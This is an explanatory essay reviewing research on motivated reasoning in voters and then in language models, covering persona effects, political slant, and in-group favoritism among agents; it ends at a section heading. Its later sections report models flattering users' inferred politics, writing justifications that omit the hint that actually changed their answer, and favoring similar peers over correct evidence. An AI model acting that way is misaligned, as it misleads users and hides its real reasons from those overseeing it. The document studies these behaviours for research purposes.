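Suppose Carl's estimate is 60, meaning he thinks the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower than 60. True News will say "greater" if the rate is higher, and Fake News will say "greater" if it is lower, so Carl should expect that message half the time from either source. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it gives him no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of "less".

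Carl's belief about whether crime soared under Obama or hardly changed makes no difference, because his estimate already reflects it. An unbiased person should find both messages equally credible, and so should someone who generally reacts too little to new evidence or clings to earlier opinions.

Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans recruited online. It covered nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination in hiring. Participants judged messages that suited their party to be 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants' trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, was between the two. The main results replicated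 with new participants a year later.

Thaler models motivated reasoners as people who follow Bayes' rule but act as if they had an extra piece of evidence for the conclusion they prefer. The 9-point gap indicates roughly how strong this imaginary evidence was. If a person rates a welcome message 62% likely to be true and an unwelcome one 53%, the odds differ by a factor of about 1.4. That is much smaller than the ratio of 3 that Dana and Carl gave the jobs study, but even a small effect could add up if it accompanied every piece of political news.

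Participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on the political topics, but not on neutral topics. This follows from the design, in which True News tells someone whose estimate is too high that the answer is lower, and Fake News tells them it is even higher. If people's estimates tend to be wrong in the direction they would like, Fake News will tend to tell them what they want to hear.

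This is the strongest evidence that trust in a source can itself be motivated, but it depends on people giving their true median. Thaler found no sign that participants misreported it to earn more money, and the results were similar among those whose estimates were exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds. Thaler acknowledges that people may have given a hasty first estimate, then thought again when they saw the message and moved toward their party's position. This possibility is harder to exclude, but people spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones (an average of 14.8 and 14.6 seconds).

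The experiment also can't show that people wanted these conclusions for the sake of their group. Democrats who want it to be true that refugees don't increase crime may want this because other Democrats say so, or because they would like the country to admit more refugees. Race, gender, income and religion made no noticeable difference once Thaler accounted for party preference, but party preference reflects a person's values as well as their loyalties.

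### Reading about a policy and arguing about it

Political news rarely compares the truth with the reader's own best guess. To test the motive with more natural material, researchers can try to vary the motive itself. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree on this strategy, but argues that nobody has yet carried it out cleanly.

The energy-law experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook was an early attempt. According to Druckman and McGrath, party endorsements had no effect on participants who expected to justify their opinion of the law, which would mean that an accuracy goal had removed the influence of party. Pate and others later summarized a weaker result, in which these participants did not differ from people who had received no warning.

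Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found another way to separate motive from information, using the order in which people learn facts. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person learns two facts shouldn't affect their final belief. But a fact that makes someone want a particular conclusion can bias only how they read what comes after it. If Dana learns that her party supports a proposal and then reads an argument against it, a motive to defend the party could make her dismiss the argument. That motive can't affect her reading if she sees the argument first, because she doesn't yet know her party's position.

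Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real state ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Because each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, the researchers could truthfully list two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposition, either before or after they saw the politicians' names.

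Several results resembled those of the older experiments. People were about 12 percentage points more willing to vote for a proposition when they saw that politicians from their own party, rather than the other party, supported it. Reading an argument in favor instead of one against made less than half as much difference. People also rated arguments about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the arguments agreed with their initial opinion. But an endorsement had no more influence when it came before the argument than when it came after. The estimated difference was slightly opposite to the predicted direction, and the margin of error excluded a predicted effect of even one point.

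In a second experiment, with another 1,500 recruits, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned afterwards, people who argued in favor were about 7 points more supportive than people who argued against. The gap was almost 12 points among those who knew their side from the start, because their opinions had already begun to drift toward that side while they were reading.

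The extra 5 points are good evidence of motivated reasoning, because everyone eventually had the same kind of information and the same task. If people had only persuaded themselves while composing their arguments, it should not have mattered when they learned their side. Earlier argument experiments that varied this timing usually found the same effect.

Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than researchers believe and arises mainly when people are arguing. The result for arguing is convincing, but the failure to find an effect of party supports a narrower conclusion. On Kahan's account, people defend a position only if it has become a badge of their group, and a voting reform with politicians from both parties on each side does little to signal membership in either party. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their propositions were relatively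 neutral, but say they could not otherwise have varied the endorsements honestly.

Their test also doesn't show how much of the endorsement's 12-point effect came from loyalty and how much from sensible advice-taking. Someone who votes with the party out of loyalty will do so whichever screen comes first, so changing the order shows only whether the endorsement affected how people read the argument. Thaler's experiment used topics on which the parties were already far apart, which may be why it detected a bias and their test did not.

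### Answers given for show

US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. A survey in 1988 asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other strong Democrats may not have known that it had fallen, or they may have known but been unwilling to say anything good about Reagan.

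Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) discuss this survey in *You Cannot be Serious*. They reasoned that insincere answers should become less common when people are paid for correct ones. In 2004 and 2008, they asked two nationally representative samples of Americans, 2,129 people in all, about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. In 2004, they offered some people $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, they offered some $2 and showed others a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking them to be as accurate as possible. A time limit on each question made it harder to look up the answers.

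Both the money and the message significantly reduced the difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier version of the study's abstract, quoted by Washington Monthly, put the reduction at about half. Because the message worked without any money, people were probably not just giving whatever answers they thought would earn a reward. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat questions of fact as questions of opinion unless something prompts them not to.

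Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people small amounts for correct answers, and added payments for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between the parties shrank sharply. The payments for "don't know" showed that people often realize how little they know about politics, which payments for correct answers alone could not show. An ordinary survey hides this when people are pressed to answer. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), a review of this research, notes that many political scientists think people make up their survey answers on the spot. A Democrat who says that unemployment rose under Reagan may be guessing rather than lying or reporting a belief.

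It is tempting to treat the part of the gap that payment removes as insincere and the part that remains as real belief. But payment can change how hard people think as well as how honest they are. Prior and colleagues describe three ways in which it might work:

- A person who knows an awkward fact may become willing to report it.
- A person who would have stopped searching their memory at the first convenient answer may keep looking.
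- A person with nothing to remember may make a more careful guess. For example, a Democrat might ordinarily assume that unemployment is high because a Republican is president, but think of better clues when money is at stake.

Payment changes sincerity only when it makes people more willing to report a fact they already know. Some of the gap that payment removes may have been motivated reasoning, because people who stop searching once they find a convenient answer are reasoning in the way Kunda described.

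There is little direct evidence of how much harder people thought. Prior and colleagues report median screen times of 30 seconds for people offered money, 22 seconds for those who saw the accuracy message and 9 seconds for those who received neither. This suggests that people noticed the instructions. But the first two groups may have taken longer only because they had longer instructions to read.

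The partisan gap that remains when survey respondents are paid for correct answers is just as hard to interpret. Some of it may exist because Democrats and Republicans have read different news, even if they read it without bias. Some may come from years of motivated reasoning, which a dollar offered at the end of a survey can't undo. Payment experiments are therefore better at showing that surveys exaggerate disagreement about facts than at measuring how much of the disagreement is motivated.

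Researchers also can't pay people for correct answers to questions that have none, such as whether Cohen's students should support a welfare program. Druckman and McGrath add that people may have a practical reason to exaggerate on such questions, since polls can influence policy. A Republican who mildly opposes a climate law might tell a pollster that they strongly oppose it. Such exaggeration could explain some apparent cases of people moving away from a message. Nearly all apparent cases come from studies of policy preferences, not factual beliefs.

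Thaler's experiment is less exposed to the problem because it rewarded accurate judgments throughout. Half the participants could also revise their estimates after seeing the message, and they followed messages that suited their party more readily than messages that didn't. Thaler argues that people who only wanted to cheer for their party would have done so in their first estimate and had no reason to go further. That is plausible but not certain, since a message about a political opponent could provoke someone to slant their estimate further toward their party.

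Another objection is that unpaid answers may be the ones that matter. In response to the findings of Bullock and others, Econlib (2013) pointed out that real elections resemble the condition without payment, since one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. This is a fair point about people who don't bother to think, because they won't bother in the voting booth either. It applies less to people who know the truth and hide it. Ballots are secret, so a Democrat who knows that unemployment fell can take that into account when voting without admitting it to anyone.

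### Too little thought

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who helped to develop the prior-belief objection, argue in *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022) that reasoning leads to more accurate beliefs in many and perhaps most cases, and that partisan bias does not usually control it. On this view, a person who believes a false political headline has probably not thought about it enough. Pennycook and Rand recommend giving people accurate information and encouraging them to think more critically.

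People who do better on tests of analytic thinking also judge political headlines more accurately. This is the main evidence against the view that people use reasoning mainly to defend their side. If they did, those who reason well should be especially good at talking themselves into false stories that suit them. But the evidence is a correlation, and analytic people may also know more about politics or read better newspapers, either of which would help them spot a false story without extra thought.

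Experiments that make people think harder are more informative. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* describes two large ones on party cues. Information about a policy made people rely less on which party supported it, but effortful thinking by itself did not. These experiments concerned support for policies, not belief in headlines, so they don't refute Pennycook and Rand. But they suggest that telling people to think harder will achieve little if they lack useful information.

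In *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021) compared the two accounts by surveying 12,490 people in 17 countries, including the United States, before any COVID-19 vaccine was approved. If analytic people use their ability to defend their political side, the left and right should differ most among the most analytic people. They found no strong evidence of this. But analytic thinking didn't reliably lead to caution either. Open-minded people were more likely to keep their distance from others and to support restrictions, while people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were somewhat less careful about hygiene.

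This is weak evidence against identity-protective cognition. Political orientation had little to do with how people responded to the pandemic, so there may have been no group position to defend.

Thaler's results are harder to explain by lack of thought. More thought can help a person spot an implausible headline, but it could not show that one of Thaler's messages was more credible than the other. Mistakes caused by lack of thought should have gone in both directions, but participants' mistakes favored their own party.

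Even so, lack of thought and bias can work together. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Exley and Kessler in which people made errors in simple addition when the errors led to more pleasant beliefs. They would presumably have got the sums right with more care, but carelessness alone doesn't explain why their errors favored pleasant beliefs. Similarly, inattention may let people believe false headlines, while loyalty helps determine which ones they believe. If so, getting people to slow down should make them believe fewer false headlines, but the ones they still believe should continue to favor their own side.

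## What motivated reasoning would mean in a language model

A language model has no vote and no friends or community standing to lose, so Kahan's incentive argument gives no reason to expect it to read the minimum-wage study the way Dana does. But that argument only explains why people acquire the goal of defending their group's conclusions, and a model might acquire such a goal in another way.

A model's reasoning counts as motivated only if something in the model or its instructions favors a particular conclusion regardless of the evidence, and changes how much weight the model gives that evidence, not just its final answer. To count as identity-protective cognition, the reasoning must also favor the conclusion that suits a group.

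In one respect, motivated reasoning is easier to test in a model than in a person like Dana. A model can start each conversation with no memory of the others, so researchers can give it the study with the original results and with the opposite ones, hundreds of times each, and change a single word of its instructions between conversations.

### Five things that can look alike

Suppose a chatbot reads the study and, like Dana, finds the jobs comparison convincing and the survey of hours weak. The table lists five possible explanations.

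| Explanation | What the model does | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated partisan patterns | Continues the text as partisans in its training text often did | The skew appears with familiar topics and wording, and disappears when the same numbers concern an invented dispute |
| Fixed political slant | Favors one side's conclusions throughout | The lean stays the same whatever the persona and whoever is asking |
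| Playing a persona | Writes what the assigned character would say | The answer changes with the persona, but the model reads the evidence correctly once told to drop the character |
| Sycophancy | Moves toward what the user seems to believe | The answer changes with the user's identity or opinion while the persona stays the same |
| Directional goal | Weighs evidence by whether it supports a favored conclusion | The model rates the same methods differently when only the result's meaning for its group changes, even if told that accuracy is all that counts |

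A fixed slant can work like a prior belief, so it is not in itself motivated reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a slant is fixed. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the same political questions and varied only how the asker described themselves. By default, the models' answers were mostly closer to those of Democrats, but this reversed when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

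Telling a model "I am a Republican" tests for sycophancy, while telling it "you are a Republican" assigns it a persona. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two by first varying what the user discloses and then adding a persona for the model.

Playing a persona is the hardest of these to distinguish from a directional goal, for much the same reason that expressive responding is hard to detect in people. Researchers can pay people for correct answers, but a model can't use money, so they have to instruct it to be accurate instead. If its answer then improves, it may have been playing a role before, or the new instruction may have changed how it reasons.

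A directional goal also need not involve a group. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to their own earlier answers even when they receive contrary evidence. They weigh the evidence in a skewed way, though not to protect an identity.

### How human bias could get into a model

Human bias could enter a model through its training text, the ratings of its answers, its instructions, or information about the user.

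In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three models whose data are public. Only a few percent of the documents took a political side, but left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The imbalance was greatest in the data for the later stages of training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88). Most of the models already expressed these positions before the later stages began.

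This could explain a slant, but Ceron and colleagues counted which side the documents took and did not measure how their writers handled evidence. People of every party have written criticism of studies they disliked. A model could learn that habit too, along with what it needs to know about partisans to play one.

Ratings are a second possible source. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers human raters would prefer, then use its scores in place of new ratings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), every ordinary reward model tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The raters' politics are unlikely to be the whole reason, because reward models trained only on data about truthfulness did the same in 11 of 12 cases, even after the researchers excluded the explicitly political content they found.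 Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which would encourage sycophancy whatever their politics.

Instructions can bias a model directly. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while models playing left-leaning and right-leaning users became polarized over them. A model can also respond to information about the user that nobody meant to give. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a bare multiple-choice question leads models to infer that the user is an academic who expects a left-leaning answer.

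### Whether a motive needs a stake

Someone who denies that models can engage in motivated reasoning may argue that a goal has to matter to whoever has it. Dana wants her party to be right, and she would lose something by concluding that it was wrong. On this view, a model has nothing to lose in a conversation, so it has no goals, and its skewed answers only imitate those of people who have them.

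*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this side, finding no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. A model's words could refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares talk of a model's beliefs to saying that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. But the paper does not claim that a system built on a language model could never properly be said to have beliefs.

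The main reply is to define beliefs and goals by the behavior they explain. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes a theory called interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires explains its behavior well. By this standard, people have beliefs and desires but apples do not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire would also attribute them to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. Theories that require a system to be organized internally like a human mind might not.

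People often object that a model's answers may change with the user or the wording, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs or goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses this objection and treats the question as largely empirical. A model that defends Democrats under one persona and Republicans under another certainly has no lasting loyalty to either party, but people can favor a group without lasting loyalty to it, as the teenagers in Tajfel's experiments did with the "overestimators".

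Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) define motivation purely by behavior in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale. Telling a model that a task was futile lowered its rating and the apparent effort in its answer. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but make no claim about an inner state. However, being motivated to do a task is different from being motivated to reach a particular conclusion, as in motivated reasoning.

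In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favored answer A. They call the reasoning motivated if the hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer. In these cases, the model often wrote a justification for the new answer that didn't mention the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a program to predict these switches from a model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case that would involve a switch and one that would not, the program correctly identified the switch 65 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models may have settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards, or the program may have detected which questions were hard enough for a hint to matter. Either way, the definition is too broad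 to identify bias, since a student who changes an answer because an expert disagrees may be taking good advice.

People who write an essay for a position they don't hold often move toward that position, especially if they think they chose to write it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Starting from the idea that models have no self, they predicted that choice would make no difference to GPT-4o. But its ratings moved toward the essay it had written, and they moved further when the instructions had told it that it could choose freely.

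The prediction was wrong, but that doesn't show that GPT-4o has a self. Models tend to continue in the tone of the text so far, which could explain the basic shift. That tendency doesn't easily explain the effect of choice, but the model may have reproduced a pattern from its training text, which presumably describes many people who stand by what they chose to do.

Training may also give a model something like a stake in certain answers. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models rewarded for one kind of answer later justified that kind of answer when instructed to give the opposite.

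The behavioral reply is right that motivated reasoning does not require a stake. The same reading of the study would be just as biased if Dana had nothing to lose by dissenting. But a behavioral definition has to require a change in how the model weighs evidence, or it will also count models that take advice or play a role when instructed to.

### A model that misreads a table

Suppose a model without a persona reads Kahan and colleagues' gun-control table correctly, and researchers then tell it that it is a liberal Democrat. It still correctly reads the skin-cream table and the version of the gun-control table in which the ban reduced crime. But when given the version in which the ban increased crime, it answers that the ban worked.

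If motives require having something at stake, the model is only playing a part and isn't protecting an identity. On the behavioral view, the model may well be engaging in motivated reasoning, because it misread the numbers only when they were unfavorable to its assigned group.

Comparing the model's answers with and without a persona makes two of the five explanations less likely. A fixed slant should also have affected the answers without a persona. Sycophancy is less likely if the user disclosed nothing about themselves, although someone who asks a model to be a Democrat may seem to want a Democratic answer.

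In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) describe how such a misreading could happen even if the reasoner has no stake in the answer. They propose that people, like language models, act by completing patterns, in effect working out what someone like them does in a situation like this. They illustrate this with an invented train of thought about the gun-control table. The reasoner believes in gun control and notices that crime fell in most of the cities with a ban. Calculating the ratios then gives the opposite answer, so the reasoner suspects a mistake, decides that the cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, and goes back to the raw counts.

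On this account, the reasoner's identity makes each of these thoughts likely to come next, with no need for a built-in reward. If people reason this way, models' lack of a stake in the conclusion doesn't distinguish them from people. But the illustration doesn't match the original experiment well. Leibo and colleagues suggest that numeracy makes the excuses easier to produce, whereas numerate people in the experiment did, if anything, slightly better than others on discordant tables.

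Researchers could learn more by changing the instructions:

- They could tell the model to drop the character. If it then reads the table correctly, it was probably performing.
- They could replace gun control with an invented dispute and state which side the model's party takes. If the misreading persists, the model is not just repeating old arguments about guns.
- They could ask for the percentages before the answer. A model that calculates them correctly and then dismisses them is discounting the evidence, while one that goes wrong only when nobody asks for them may be stopping its search too early.

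If the model kept misreading the table after being told to drop the character, and did the same with an invented dispute, it would be fair to call this motivated reasoning. Even then, the result would not show that the model favors a party when nobody has assigned it one.

### Four human studies repeated on ten models

Pate and colleagues tested whether models without a persona respond to the same prompts that are supposed to motivate people. They chose ten models from five families, with one model in each family that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. They gave the models the information and questions from four earlier studies of 8,558 people in total.

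Two of these were the party-cue experiments, one on the energy law and one on oil drilling and the DREAM Act. In the third, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) measured support for fracking and carbon nanotubes. Some participants had first read messages that politicized the science, in some cases with warnings or corrections. In the fourth, Mullinix (2016) asked about a tax cut and an education bill, and varied which party supported the proposal, how polarized the parties were, and how much the proposal would affect the participant.

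Pate and colleagues sought 3,574 responses from each model, with at least 44 in each of 73 conditions. To compare the models with people, they used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of conditions, one checks whether the condition with the higher average among people also had the higher average in the model. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

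Four conditions make six pairs. If the model's ranking matches the people's on five pairs and differs on one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The table shows tau for support of the policies and technologies. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and a dash means more than 10% of the model's responses were missing in at least one condition.

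| Model | Energy law | Fracking, nanotubes | Drilling, DREAM Act | Tax cut, education bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53* | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 | – | – | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.42* | – | – | – |
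| Mistral Small 4 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31* | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.28 | – | – |

Most of the correlations are weak, and only 3 of the 22 are significant. Even at the highest correlation, 0.53, GPT-4o mini differed from people on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

Pate and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of the arguments with people's. In the study of drilling and the DREAM Act, where some arguments were stronger than others, most models agreed moderately with people. In the study of the tax cut and the education bill, only the cues about parties and personal importance changed, and no model's ratings correlated significantly with people's. This suggests that the models responded somewhat to the quality of an argument but not to the cues around it, which did influence people.

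### How much the null result shows

Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona do not appear to mimic human motivated reasoning. Their experiment found little sign of it, but that is weak evidence that these models are incapable of it.

The main difficulty is that the prompts may not have created a motive. Participants in the energy-law experiment learn that they will have to justify their party affiliation, which reminds a Republican of a loyalty they already have. A model without a persona has no affiliation to justify. Where the original studies reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left. But leaning left is not the same as belonging to a party, and it gives a model no obvious reason to follow Democratic leaders.

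Refusals also left 18 of the 40 cells empty, and the missing answers were not random. Some models replied that they were AI systems without opinions. In the energy-law study, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when told that it would have to justify its party affiliation, the condition meant to produce bias. In the study of drilling and the DREAM Act, six models withheld answers mainly in the control conditions, which gave them no arguments to consider.

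The comparison with people has limits. The models supported fracking and nanotubes almost unanimously in every condition, which left little variation to compare with the human pattern. Some of the human averages came from fewer than 50 people, so even a second group of people would not have reproduced them exactly, and the analysis doesn't show how close that group would have come. The models were also small or old, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones available when the study appeared in 2026.

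One of two further checks partly addresses the problem of refusals. Pate and colleagues asked the five models that do not reason at length to explain their reasoning before answering. The number of empty cells for these models fell from 7 to 3 out of 20, but the correlations with people were still weak, and the only significant one was negative. Missing answers therefore probably don't fully explain the poor match.

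In the other check, some of the models had personas that reflected the participants in the study of fracking and nanotubes, including their party, ideology, age and income. The answers changed, but every value of tau was below 0.24 and none was significant. Although these personas included a party, that study varied messages about science, not party cues, and carbon nanotubes are not closely associated with either party. The check therefore can't show whether a model with a partisan persona would defend its party's position.

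## Group favoritism in language models

Pate and colleagues mentioned political parties to models that had not been assigned a persona and found little sign of human-like motivated reasoning. Other researchers have tried simpler cues, such as the word "we", a peer with a similar background or a team named after a color, and have often found favoritism. They measured how warmly a model writes about a group, whose answers it accepts and how it divides points. Only the experiments on accepting answers test whether group membership changes how much weight a model gives to evidence.

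### What training text teaches

People tend to write more warmly about "us" than about "them", and language models trained to predict their writing learn to do the same. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured this in 77 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024). They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

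Of the 77 models, 56 could continue an opening such as "We are" without further instructions. In their sentences, the odds of a positive statement were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". All but four of the 56 favored "we", and all but six disparaged "they". Hu and colleagues applied the same test to sentences by human writers, from four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. In those sentences, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively, and most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average.

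These models are old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and the newest of the 77 from early 2024. More than half were trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Models with that later training generally showed less bias, but it did not disappear. In real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, the odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher when the model wrote "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57% higher when it wrote "They are". Both figures were higher for the people talking to the chatbots, at 86% and 158%.

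To test whether training text causes the pattern, Hu and colleagues trained some of the older models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. This raised the "We are" figure for those models from 86% to 361% and the "They are" figure from 83% to 550%. After training on Republican posts, the smallest version of GPT-2 wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America," even though there was still nothing in the prompt about who "they" were.

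The researchers then repeated the training with filtered posts. Removing half of the sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them" made only a small difference. Removing all such sentences left GPT-2 about as biased as before the extra training, or less biased. This is good evidence that a model learns this bias from its training text, at least for a small model from 2019.

It is less clear whether this habit amounts to favoring a group. Many sentences on the web that begin with "We are" come from companies describing their own services, and a model that continues in that style is writing advertising copy. The models in this test also had no group of their own and no evidence to judge. A model could write positively about "us" and still evaluate Dana's minimum-wage study fairly.

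In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models released between 2023 and 2025. Nearly all also wrote more positively about "us" and more negatively about "them", but many of the effects were modest, raising the odds by 20% or less. Models with assistant training again showed smaller differences in tone. Their sentences about "them" still tended to be slightly more toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The gap was usually between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

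Mandarin also has a written form of "they" that refers only to women, and several models produced more toxic sentences after it than after the ordinary form. In one model that Liu and colleagues tested on 240 social groups, the bias was strong for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but weak or reversed for groups defined by education. A general preference for "us" would not produce these differences, so the model had probably also learned what people write about particular groups.

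### Agents that hear from a similar and a dissimilar peer

Whose answer a model accepts is closer to the question of how it weighs evidence. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested this with agents, in this case models that each had a persona. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Each trial had three steps:

1. The agent answers a multiple-choice question alone.
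2. It reads the answers of two peers who disagree with each other, along with a one-sentence description of each peer. One peer's persona resembles the agent's own and the other's does not.
3. It answers the question again.

In a sample prompt, the agent is a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. The similar peer is a 34-year-old data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is a 28-year-old artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. The peers give their answers without reasons. The prompt does not remind the agent of its first answer, so an agent that switches does not know it is changing its answer.

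In the main test, both peers were wrong, and Lei and colleagues calculated

favoritism = rate of adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − rate of adopting the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

If an agent's final answer matches the similar peer's wrong answer on 30 of 100 questions and the dissimilar peer's on 10, its favoritism is 20 percentage points. An agent that ignores both peers, or follows each equally often, scores zero.

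The table shows favoritism on four sets of questions. In each cell, the first number comes from trials where the two peers differed least in their similarity to the agent. The second comes from trials where one peer was almost identical to the agent and the other was completely unrelated.

| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced exam questions | 4.3 to 20.8 | 1.0 to 20.3 | 0.0 to 35.5 |
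| Reasoning puzzles | 6.5 to 15.3 | 4.2 to 27.0 | 7.7 to 48.5 |
| Common misconceptions | −1.2 to 10.0 | −2.4 to 21.1 | −1.2 to 27.8 |
| Social stereotypes | 1.4 to 12.9 | 2.8 to 24.1 | 4.3 to 24.9 |

Favoritism was small or absent when the peers differed only a little. All three models clearly favored the similar peer when the peers differed as much as possible, and Qwen3-8B did so most strongly on each of these four sets.

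Lei and colleagues also had one of the peers give the correct answer. The next table shows the agents' accuracy on the advanced exam questions when the peers differed most.

| Peers' answers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 52.8% | 61.5% | 28.1% |
| Only the dissimilar peer right | 58.0% | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| Only the similar peer right | 87.0% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

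A correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points, while one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. DeepSeek-V3 gained 25 points from the similar peer and nothing from the dissimilar one. Qwen3-8B improved with both, but much more with the similar peer. This is the study's most worrying result, because the agents failed to use correct answers they had been given.

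When the researchers removed the descriptions of the peers, favoritism fell to nearly zero. They take this as confirmation that identity causes the bias. The result does rule out some accidental difference between the two peers' answers, and it shows that the agents used the descriptions. It does not show why they used them, because an agent that reads only "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2" cannot tell which peer resembles it, and so could not have favored that peer for any reason, good or bad.

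### Whether similarity is a sign of reliability

An agent might follow the similar peer because it takes similarity as a sign that the peer is right. On a programming question, a software engineer has good reason to trust a data scientist over an artist. People's responses to party cues are ambiguous in the same way.

Expertise alone probably doesn't explain the results. Lei and colleagues drew their personas from a large and varied collection, so some agents were presumably artists whose dissimilar peer was an engineer. If agents were only looking for the best-qualified peer, the artists would often have followed the engineer, and much of the difference should have canceled out. The published averages don't show whether artists did this, but a simple breakdown by occupation would.

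An agent could also trust similar peers because it considers its own judgment sound and expects someone with the same background to have sound judgment too. Lei and colleagues reject such explanations because GPT-4o also gave more weight to similar peers on problems with no definite answer, where it had to judge whether a new fact made a conclusion more or less likely. But some people judge likelihood better than others, so reliability still matters on these problems.

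Models can make good use of information about a source's reliability. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a language model records about two invented entities and asked which one the records favored. They then added another analyst's conclusion and that analyst's accuracy on twenty earlier questions. In 94.7% of 550 measurements, the model's opinion shifted in the direction that a Bayesian rule predicted, which includes moving away from the conclusion of an analyst who is usually wrong. Lei and colleagues' agents had no such record, so they could judge which peer to believe only by persona. If a future experiment gave both peers the same record and the agents still preferred the one more like themselves, reliability would be a much weaker explanation.

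### Choosing between two wrong answers

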